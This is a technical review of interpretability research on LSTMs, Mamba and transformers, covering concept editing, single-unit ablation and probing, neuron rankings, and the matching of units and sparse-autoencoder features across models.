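Getting the model to produce a new word is an easy test for this method, because the lens defines a word's direction by its average effect on that word's score. A push along that direction should usually make the word more likely. A harder test is whether the model can use the new concept to infer something else. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about the scientist's first name, the answer should change from Albert to Isaac.

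In this case, sign-guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream made all four recurrent models tested answer "Newton". Across 90 such two-step questions, the same kind of edit led Mamba-2 to the correct new answer only 6 times, and in 37 cases the model named the edited concept itself.

Mamba-2's limited ability explains part of this. Before any edits, it answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly. But even on these 25, it gave the correct new answer only 4 times after the edit and named the concept 10 times.

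Editing more of the network sometimes made the results worse. In Mamba-3, changing only the state gave the correct new answer in 16 of 90 cases. Changing the residual stream as well gave no correct answers, and in 74 cases the model named the edited concept itself. Mamba-2 showed the same pattern on a question about a capital city. After an edit from Sweden to Hungary, it answered "Budapest" when the researchers changed only the state, but "Hungary" when they changed both. A likely explanation is that the stronger edit makes the concept's own name so probable that it displaces the answer, but Wang and Reid did not record the probabilities needed to check this.

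A concept is readable if the lens can recover it from the state, influential if changing its direction alters the output, and correctly used if the rest of the computation changes to match. In Mamba-2, the word "Newton" was influential because editing it changed the answer, but the model did not use it correctly because the new answer was not "Isaac".

A readable concept may not be necessary for the answer. In another experiment, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most active word directions from Mamba-2's state at every position, in all 33 blocks of the middle half. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. This does not prove that the state is irrelevant, because the model may have used copies of the same information in the residual stream or in other directions of the state. But a high score for the lens, as for a probe, does not by itself show that the model relies on what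 the lens finds.

The lens also gives directions only to single tokens, so it can miss a concept whose name takes several tokens. The tests left out such names. The pure Mamba models in the study are small, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They differ from one another and from the transformers in training data, vocabulary and ability, so the differences between the models' scores cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

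## Testing subsets of units by removal and by probing

The Jacobian lens uses directions that involve all the units in a recurrent state. Older studies test whether a few of a network's units encode a particular property. Picking units by eye from plots is unreliable, so researchers usually choose them by how strongly a unit's activity correlates with a label, how large its weight is in a probe, or how much the network's performance falls without it.

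Researchers can then test the chosen units in two ways. They can train a probe on those units alone to see whether the units encode the property, and they can remove the units from the network, usually by setting them to zero, to see whether its performance depends on them. The two tests often give different results because a network can store the same information in several places.

### One unit for sentiment

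Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current input, with one layer of 4,096 units. They used no sentiment labels to train it.

After training, the researchers ran the network on IMDB film reviews and took tanh of the final cell state. They fitted a linear probe to predict whether each review was positive or negative. The probe had an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the error and so drives many of them to zero. The final values of one unit formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for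 a probe on all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues conclude that this one number holds almost all the sentiment information that the network retains. The figures support only the weaker claim that the other units add little once the probe includes this one. The other 4,095 units could still contain a second copy of the information, and training a probe on them alone would test this. The training text probably matters too. Knowing whether a customer is pleased helps a lot in predicting the rest of a product review, and a network trained on an encyclopedia would benefit less from a unit for sentiment.

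To test whether the unit also affects the output, the researchers fixed it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive with +1 and negative with −1, although some of the negative ones also contained favourable sentences such as "Great little item". The unit therefore influences the sentiment of the output but doesn't completely control it.

### Two units for grammatical number

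Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, chose their units by removal instead. They studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. The model read each sentence up to the verb, such as "greet" in "the boys near the car greet", and was counted as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number. They then repeated the test once for each of the 1,300 units, with that unit set to zero.

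Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had by far the largest effects. The table shows the model's accuracy on some of the tasks. "Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Between subject and verb | Subject | Noun in between | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | singular | none | 100% | little change | little change |
| Two adverbs joined by "and" | singular | none | 98.7% | little change | 82.0% |
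| Two adverbs joined by "and" | plural | none | 99.3% | 79.2% | little change |
| "near the cars" | singular | plural | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "near the car" | plural | singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "near the cars" | plural | plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without the relevant unit, the model does no better than guessing when a noun of the opposite number comes before the verb. The drops in accuracy, 33 and 44 percentage points on 600 sentences, are far too large to be the result of picking from 1,300 candidates by chance. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings also held in networks trained from other starting points.

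On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 made little difference. Evidently, a unit can be essential for one kind of sentence even if removing it barely changes the average accuracy over mixed sentences.

When the model reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and its forget gate closes, so the cell drops its old content and stores a negative value. Over the next words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's output weights to singular verbs are negative, so its negative activity raises their scores. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

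Suppose the cell holds −1.2 after "the boy", and the next words are "near the cars". If the forget gate stays at 0.98 and the input gate at 0.02, and the candidate value at "cars" is +1, the cell still holds about −1.11 afterwards. If the forget gate were closed and the input gate open at "cars", the cell would hold +1 instead.

The actual gates differ from this scheme in that the input gate is still partly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

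### What removing one unit at a time misses

Removing any single unit did little harm when the verb came soon after the subject. This could mean that the network stores the subject's number in several units, so Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict that number from the activity of all the units except 776 and 988. They trained it on the activity at the subject and then applied it to later words.

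The decoder worked for a few words, but its AUC fell to about zero when a noun of the opposite number appeared, which means that it almost always gave the wrong answer. These other units therefore encode the number of the most recent noun, much like the states that Giulianelli and colleagues found in sentences where an LSTM later chose the wrong verb. The researchers identified ten such units in the second layer, none of which they had found by testing units one by one. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten (they tried 1,000 sets).

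The number units also need a signal for when to store and when to forget. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence's structure, using sentences in which depth did not simply increase with position. The probe explained 85% of the variance, and a few units had unusually large weights. On most of the sentences with an intervening noun, removing these units together reduced accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size did.

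One of them, unit 1150, stays positive from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and those to their input gates are exceptionally negative. While active, it pushes the number units to keep their stored values and block new input.

The connection weights are convincing evidence that this account describes one route. But when Lakretz and colleagues removed each unit separately, only removing the number units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance. If unit 1150 were the only source of the signal, removing it should have been about as harmful. Other units, or the gates' own constants, must be able to keep the gates in roughly the right position.

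### Ranking every unit with a probe

Removing units one at a time is slow, and there are too many possible groups to test them all. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, therefore ranked all the units at once by their weights in a probe. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on tagged sentences and record the activity of every unit at every word.
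2. Train a linear probe to predict the tags, with a penalty of λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ² on its weights θ.
3. For each tag, sort the units by the absolute value of their weights.
4. Take the top units for each tag that together hold a small percentage of its total weight, and put them first in the ranking.
5. Raise the percentage in steps to 100, adding the units that are new at each step.

The first part of the penalty is the L1, or lasso, penalty that Radford and colleagues used, and the second is the ridge penalty. Dalvi and colleagues combine them in an elastic net because the two penalties treat correlated units differently.

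Suppose two units both represent whether a noun is plural. Unit a is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, and unit b is +0.9 and −0.9. A probe with weights w_a and w_b gives the right output, +1 or −1, whenever w_a + 0.9 w_b = 1. Among these probes, the lasso penalty is smallest when w_a = 1 and w_b = 0, since unit b alone would need a weight of 1.11. The ridge penalty is smallest when w_a is about 0.55 and w_b is about 0.50.

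Suppose the network itself computes 2a + 2b and produces a plural verb if the sum is positive. For a plural noun the sum is 3.8. Without unit a it is 1.8, and without unit b it is 2, so the network still produces a plural verb. Only removing both units brings the sum to zero.

| Measure | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in a lasso probe | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in a ridge probe | 0.55 | 0.50 |
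| Weight in an elastic net with equal penalties | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Loss of accuracy when removed alone | 0 | 0 |

A researcher would conclude from the lasso probe that the property is encoded in one unit, but from removal that neither unit matters. Removal tests would be more informative if they recorded probabilities as well as choices. If the network turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function, removing unit a lowers the probability of the plural verb from 98% to 86%, even though accuracy doesn't change.

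Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 10⁻⁵ because this kept the probe accurate. But its accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across penalties from zero to 10⁻⁵, so accuracy is weak evidence of which division of weight among correlated units is correct.

### What the ranking found in translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues applied this method to translation models with LSTM encoders and to LSTM language models. To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of units. They either set all other units to zero and left the probe unchanged, or trained a new probe on the units they kept. These are the results for English parts of speech.

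| Units kept | Translation, same probe | Translation, new probe | Language model, same probe | Language model, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 62.4% |

The first version is almost circular, because the bottom units are by definition the ones the probe weighted least. The new probes are more informative. The lowest-ranked tenth of the translation model's units still gave 80.6% accuracy, so information about parts of speech is available nearly everywhere. The gap between top and bottom units is wider in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model spreads information more evenly, but note that this could be because it reads the text in both directions. Reading in both directions also gives it more units, so 10% of them is a larger set.

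The baseline deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Choosing each word's most frequent tag is right for 91.6% of English words, which is within two percentage points of both probes' accuracy. For French, the language model's probe did worse than this baseline on parts of speech, and the translation model's probe did worse on word forms. The paper mentions only the first result. A probe could reach such scores just by identifying words, so its top units may be those that best distinguish words.

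This may also explain which properties seemed local. Nouns and verbs took several dozen units, while months of the year took only a couple. There are only twelve months, so a unit that reacts to a handful of words is enough, whereas no small set of words covers the nouns. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used a similar probe on transformers and also found verbs spread over many units and interjections concentrated in fewer.

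For a second ranking, which uses no tags, Dalvi and colleagues trained three networks for the same task on different data and scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network. Setting the top 50 units (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered the translation models' scores by 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with 0.5 for the bottom 50. Removing the top units from the part-of-speech ranking did less damage, so the units that best reveal a word's part of speech are not the ones that matter most for translation.

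### Encoded in a unit, or used by the model

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two errors in this kind of study. One is judging a ranking of units by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, since a good probe can do well with badly chosen units. The other is assuming that the model uses any information that a probe can extract from it.

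They studied two multilingual transformers, mainly M-BERT, whose vectors have 768 units per layer. They compared three rankings for properties such as tense, number and gender. One used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. Another used a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each unit's values follow a normal distribution and adds whichever unit improves its accuracy most. The third needed no probe. It scored unit i by the differences between its average values q_i for the possible labels z:

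r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|

Antverg and Belinkov tested both probes with every ranking, with each ranking reversed, and with a random order, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with randomly ordered or even reverse-ranked units than the other did with its own top-ranked units. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate but less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so part of its success came from memorising words. With small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

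The second experiment changed the top-ranked units and recorded which word the model then produced. M-BERT had the complete sentence as input, so it could normally reproduce each word when the units were left unchanged. A change counted as successful if the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes".

Setting units to zero had remarkably little effect. The researchers could remove about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 before the output changed, and when errors did appear, most were unrelated common words or punctuation. They then tried shifting each chosen unit towards its average for another label:

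new h_i = h_i + α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z))

The factor α_i was larger for units higher in the ranking. Shifting 50 units in layer 2 to change the gender of Spanish words altered 49% of the words, and 37% were still the right word but with the gender changed. Setting the same 50 units to zero altered only 1% of the words, none in the intended way.

The ranking without a probe usually did worst at predicting the label but was generally best at changing the output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the units that encode a property overlap only partly with those the model uses.

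The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison favours the third ranking. That ranking selects the units with the largest differences between averages, and the shift moves each unit in proportion to the same difference. For a property with two labels, the selected units are therefore exactly those that the test will move furthest. The comparison would be fairer if the shifts were rescaled so that all three rankings changed the vector by the same distance. The shifts were also large, with α_i up to 8, which helps explain why they had so much more effect than setting the units to zero.

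### Why zero can be the wrong replacement

Setting a unit to zero removes its information only if zero is a neutral value for the rest of the network. Suppose a unit's value u is 0.6 after singular subjects and 0.9 after plural ones, and the next layer computes 10u − 7.5, with a positive result leading to a plural verb. The table shows the result for four values of u.

| Value of the unit | Singular subject | Plural subject |
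|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Zero | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Average (0.75) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a sentence with the opposite number | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The network has never encountered a result of −7.5, which is five times as far from zero as the usual values. Setting the unit to zero makes the network choose the singular verb every time. Accuracy therefore stays at 100% for singular subjects and falls to 0% for plural ones, which makes the unit look specialized for plurals, although it identifies singular and plural equally well.

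Lakretz and colleagues found this kind of one-sided effect, so the ablation results alone do not prove that unit 776 specialises in plurals. The gates provide the missing evidence, because the input gate of each number unit opens for only one kind of subject. After the other kind, the unit's cell should hold little. Zero is then close to a value that the unit normally takes, and naturally represents the absence of a subject of the kind that opens the gate.

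Using the average removes the unit's information without causing the extreme result in the example. But the unit in the example has two typical values and may never take the average, which lies between them. Swapping in the unit's value from another real sentence avoids this problem. It also allows a stronger prediction, that the verb should switch between singular and plural. Yarden and colleagues made such swaps in Mamba's gates and found the expected effect in both directions.

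Even a swapped value can create an unfamiliar combination, with one unit indicating a plural subject and ten others a singular one. Fixing a unit for a whole sentence adds another problem. Because the network is recurrent, the fixed value enters every gate at every later step, and the state can move further and further from anything the network produced in training. Changing the unit at only one word limits this, though the network may then overwrite the new value before it has any effect. Radford and colleagues took the riskier approach and held their unit at ±1, limits that an LSTM's hidden state can approach but never reach. The network still wrote mostly readable reviews, so it is hard to dismiss the result as a sign that the network had stopped working properly.

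### A unit or a direction across many units

These tests all count units, but a network could store a property as a direction to which every unit contributes a little. If the direction d has length 1 and is spread evenly over 650 units, each coordinate is 1/√650, or about 0.04. Setting one unit to zero then removes 1/650 of the stored value, about 0.15%. Removing units one at a time would never reveal the property, even if the network depended on it completely. Replacing the vector x with x − (x · d)d removes the whole direction in one step and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged.

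Searches over single units are biased towards properties that happen to be stored in single units. The number units show that some properties are stored this way, but not how many. Giulianelli and colleagues' method of moving the state along a probe's direction could also find information in the same network that no single unit holds.

By 2023 many researchers had stopped trying to interpret individual units in transformers. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and represents each internal vector as a combination of a few of them.

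Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe the model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. This number is not directly comparable with the two units in the LSTM, because Lakretz and colleagues looked for single units that the network needed. They also found at least twelve units in total when those for short distances are included.

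The distinction between units and directions is also not sharp. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds its activity times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Every such neuron therefore has its own direction, and the dispute is over whether these directions are as meaningful as those a researcher learns separately.

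### Chosen coordinates in Mamba

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, applied selection by removal to state-space models. They argue that Mamba passes information through a small number of "activation subspaces", in practice coordinates of a layer's activity, which limit its performance. They first picked the layer where a measure of how widely the model uses its parameters rose sharply, which was layer 20 in Mamba-130M. They then set the coordinates in that layer that varied most across texts to zero to see whether next-token predictions got worse.

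This procedure kept 668 of the 768 coordinates, or 87%. Even a random choice of 668 would share about 581 coordinates with this set. The set is this large partly because the researchers kept coordinates whose removal changed accuracy by less than 2% in either direction. They multiplied these coordinates by 2 and those with a larger effect by 5.

The multiplication improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task. In Mamba-130M, accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. This is evidence that the layer's output is too weak for these tasks, but not that a few coordinates are responsible, since the multiplication amplifies nearly all of them.

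Sunku Mohan and colleagues also disturbed the chosen coordinates while the model completed factual statements. They report that perplexity rose by 394.1%, but this figure is for only one of nine kinds of fact, the network that first broadcast a programme. The median rise in their table is 128%. In a transformer of similar size, perplexity fell for seven of the nine kinds, so removing its supposed knowledge units mostly improved its answers. A likely explanation is that the researchers had not found the units that matter in the transformer, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about how the two architectures store facts.

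The coordinates also probably don't belong to Mamba's memory. The paper calls them hidden states, but 768 is the width of this model's residual stream, and the recurrent state in each block is many times larger. The study probably tested the block's output to that stream, which would leave open whether a small part of the recurrent state can carry a particular property.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

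In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. A preliminary audit of the transformer Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for the much larger Kimi K3 and re-examines the image network InceptionV1, the source of the cat-and-car neuron.

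Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds to one subject with positive values and to an unrelated one with negative values has two poles with one main job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs may differ. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

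IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The method and definition appear to matter a lot in the case of an older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network has not changed, so the increase comes from better tools and a different standard, in proportions nobody has measured.

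Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence from removing MLP neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers chose these activations separately for each text, so the result means that few neurons matter at any one time, not that the model could permanently do without the rest. They also found that most neurons have only one function or one dominant function, but acknowledge that some have several unrelated meanings.

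*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, instead measures what neurons add to the output of transformers such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it raises the score of the word "John".

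This result is compatible with Cammarata's estimate but doesn't confirm it. A neuron could contribute one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes without contributing both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Removing a single neuron may therefore have little effect even when its meaning is clear.

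All the language models in these studies are transformers, and the units are MLP neurons, which do not carry information from one token to the next. An LSTM's hidden units do, and they also feed the gates and provide the basis for the next prediction. The case for analyzing single units is weakest in Mamba's recurrent state, because its coordinates are the least constrained.

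## Matching units and features between networks

Lakretz and colleagues found similar units that track grammatical number in LSTMs trained from different initial weights. The order of units is arbitrary, though, so the counterpart of unit 776 could be anywhere in another network's layer. To find it, researchers have to look for a unit that behaves the same way on the same text. In Mamba, whose coordinates have less individual meaning, researchers match learned directions instead of units.

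### Correlating every pair of units

The researcher runs both networks on the same text, records every unit's activity at every word, and computes the Pearson correlation for each pair of units:

ρ(x, y) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ (x_t − x̄)² × Σ (y_t − ȳ)²)

Here x_t and y_t are the two units' activities at word t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The correlation is 1 if the units rise and fall in proportion, −1 if they move in proportion but in opposite directions, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Rescaling a unit's activity doesn't affect the correlation's size, and taking the absolute value removes the arbitrary sign. Comparing each unit in one layer of 500 with each unit in another layer of 500 gives 250,000 correlations.

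In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched units between image networks in two ways. They first paired each unit with its best match, even if several units shared the same one, and then required a one-to-one assignment. The one-to-one pairs were often much worse. For example, if one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, one of the six must be paired with an almost unrelated unit. But even when units could share a match, 17% of units in the first layer and 92% in the fourth had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

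A unit's best match in another network can be low even when that network has the same information. Suppose unit A1 is +1 inside quotations and −1 outside, A2 is +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, and A3 tracks position in the sentence. The three properties are unrelated, and A1 and A2 each take their two values equally often. A second network stores position with the opposite sign in B1 and mixes the other two properties in B2 = (A1 + A2)/2 and B3 = (A1 − A2)/2.

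| Correlation | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (quotation) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A2 (plural subject) | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| A3 (position) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Only A3 has a perfect match, but a linear regression recovers A1 exactly as B2 + B3 and A2 as B2 − B3. If a network spread a property evenly over 25 uncorrelated units, the best correlation with any single unit would be only 0.2, but a regression on all 25 would still be perfect. In the image networks, a regression with a lasso penalty predicted first-layer units fairly well from an average of 4.7 units in the other network. It worked poorly from the third layer on, for reasons that Li, Yosinski and colleagues do not fully understand.

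### Four rankings of units in translation models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used these comparisons to find the units that matter most for translation. They expected different models to learn similar properties, so a unit with counterparts in other models should be important. They trained 18 models with two-layer LSTM encoders on United Nations documents. Three models translated English into each of five languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish), and another three copied English sentences. Each of the three models for a task had its own 500,000 training sentences.

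They ranked the 500 units in the encoder's top layer in four ways.

| Ranking | Score | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Best single match | Highest absolute correlation with any unit in any other model | Properties that at least two models store in one unit |
| Worst best match | Best match in each other model, then the lowest of these | Properties that every model stores in one unit |
| Linear regression | Error when predicting the unit from all the units of another model | Properties that other models may spread over many units |
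| SVCCA | Correlation between pairs of directions, one from each model | Shared directions, whichever units they involve |

The first ranking, which Dalvi and colleagues also used, scores a unit by its highest match across the other models, and the second scores it by its lowest. A unit with best matches of 0.9 and 0.2 in two other models therefore scores 0.9 in the first ranking and 0.2 in the second, while a unit with matches of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.6 in both. If the researcher doesn't rescale the units first, the regression ranking can favor units that hardly vary, because their values can be predicted with a small error.

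To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, then set the chosen units to zero just before the decoder used the hidden states, so the change could not build up through the encoder's recurrence. In an English–Spanish model, removing the top 50 units of any of the first three rankings lowered the translation score by 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50. Removing only the top five SVCCA directions lowered the score by 15 points, but each of those directions can involve all 500 units.

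The results support the expectation that shared units matter more, though part of the difference could arise because some unshared units stay near zero. Setting such a unit to zero has little effect, and any small fluctuations in its activity may not correlate with much. Comparing shared and unshared units with the same typical activity would separate the two explanations.

### What the shared units encoded

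Bau and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the top ten units or directions of each ranking could be explained by the current word's position in the sentence, and how much by its identity. A unit that depends only on the current word's identity carries no information beyond the word's embedding. Position is not in the embedding, so the network has to count words to track it. The table gives the number of units for which each factor explained more than half the variance.

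| Ranking | Position | Current word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single match | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Worst best match | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position explained 92% of the variance in unit 464, and the current word explained 96% of the variance in unit 228. Bau and colleagues conclude that the models store position in a few units and spread word identity over many. The regression ranking in effect uses linear probes to predict each unit, so it favours anything that is easy to extract from a whole vector. That would include word identity, since every translation model has to identify the words.

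Some shared units tracked structures that cannot be identified from a single word. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the unit that best detected text inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets was among the top 40 or so units ranked by best single match. The second-best detector in each model was usually much worse, so the property seems fairly local, as in the LSTM cells that Karpathy and colleagues plotted. In each model, the best unit for noun phrases distinguished the first word of a phrase, its later words and words outside noun phrases with 64% to 79% accuracy.

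One English–Arabic unit was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. It correlated with units in the other two English–Arabic models at 0.66 and 0.57, and with units in the French models at −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48. The signs differ because a unit's sign is arbitrary. In the models that only copied English, the strongest correlation was −0.33. Bau and colleagues suggest that tense units develop because translation requires them. The weaker correlations in the Chinese models (−0.51, −0.30 and −0.18) fit this explanation, since Chinese verbs do not mark tense.

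Changing a single unit in the English–Spanish model turned past-tense verbs into present-tense ones in 67% of cases. Changing five units altered grammatical number in at most 37% of cases and gender in at most 21%. Some of the published examples in other languages needed extreme values, such as −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. The values of an LSTM's hidden units always lie between −1 and 1, so these edits show that the decoder responds to the unit, but they don't show how it uses values in the normal range.

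### A baseline for matching units

The best of several thousand correlations will be fairly high even if single units have no special role. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) therefore repeats the search after applying a random, approximate rotation to the other model's layer. The rotated layer contains the same information but no longer has its original units. The "excess correlation" is the best correlation with the original layer minus the best correlation with the rotated one, and it measures how much the match depends on the units themselves.

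In a medium-sized GPT-2 transformer, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 5.7% in smaller GPT-2 models late in training. That share rose to 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and fell to 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so the share of neurons counted as "universal" depends heavily on the threshold. Bau and colleagues did not subtract a baseline of this kind. A baseline isn't necessary for their rankings and removal tests, but their correlations alone cannot show how much of the agreement depends on single units.

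### Sparse autoencoders

Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons, so researchers first rewrite each model's vectors with a sparse autoencoder. For a vector v and a dictionary of F learned directions, it computes:

f = ReLU(W_e v + b_e)

v ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Each f_i is the activity of one feature, and d_i is its direction. Training adjusts the encoder weights W_e, the constants b_e and the directions to reduce both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the activities. The ReLU and the penalty on that sum keep most features at zero for any given token.

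Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, with a total activity of 2.8. It also equals 2 times the third, with a total of 2, so training favours the description with one active feature. Because the dictionary can contain many more directions than the vector has coordinates, a feature can represent a property that no single unit represents.

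The correlation method can then use the activities in place of units. The two models may have vectors of different lengths, but they must split the text into the same tokens.

### Matching Mamba and Pythia by correlation

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare Mamba with a transformer in this way. They chose Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which have the same tokens and training text, and trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block. For each Pythia feature, they calculated the highest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens.

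They also estimated how high the score could reasonably be by matching Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia trained from another starting point, and with those from a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia.

| Pythia features matched with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia | 0.76 |
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95 in Mamba, while correlations between the two models' neurons were close to zero. The small gap between 0.74 and 0.76 suggests that changing the architecture matters little more than changing the starting point. The gap may understate the effect of architecture, though, because Mamba has 24 blocks and Pythia has 12, so each feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba and only 295,000 in the second Pythia.

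The matches are also more informative about simple features than complex ones. Features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, which a word embedding could identify without any context. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 usually had no recognisable meaning.

Wang and colleagues also examined Mamba's recurrent state. They gave the model sequences in which token B follows token A and A later returns, so that the model should predict B. They then swapped in parts of the computation from a sequence with a different B, and found that the state of the block in layer 17 carried most of the information. The pair entered that state at the token after B, and swapping the state's input at B itself had almost no effect. They did not find this delay in transformers. The simplified Mamba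 that Koren and colleagues analysed also differs, because the pair enters its state as soon as the model reads the second token of the pair. Two models can therefore have similar features in the residual stream but store information differently.

### The claim that 99.98% of features align

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported even closer agreement. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia, using the residual stream halfway through each model. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features for Mamba and used an existing one with 32,768 features for Pythia.

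Instead of correlating activities, they counted a feature as on whenever its activity was above zero. For a Mamba feature m and a Pythia feature p, they computed the Jaccard overlap:

J(m, p) = (tokens where both are on) / (tokens where at least one is on)

Nagaraj and colleagues kept the highest of the 32,768 overlaps for each Mamba feature, and these ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. They called a feature aligned if its highest overlap was above 0.35, which was true of 12,285 features (99.98%). They interpret this as evidence that the two architectures learn nearly identical concepts.

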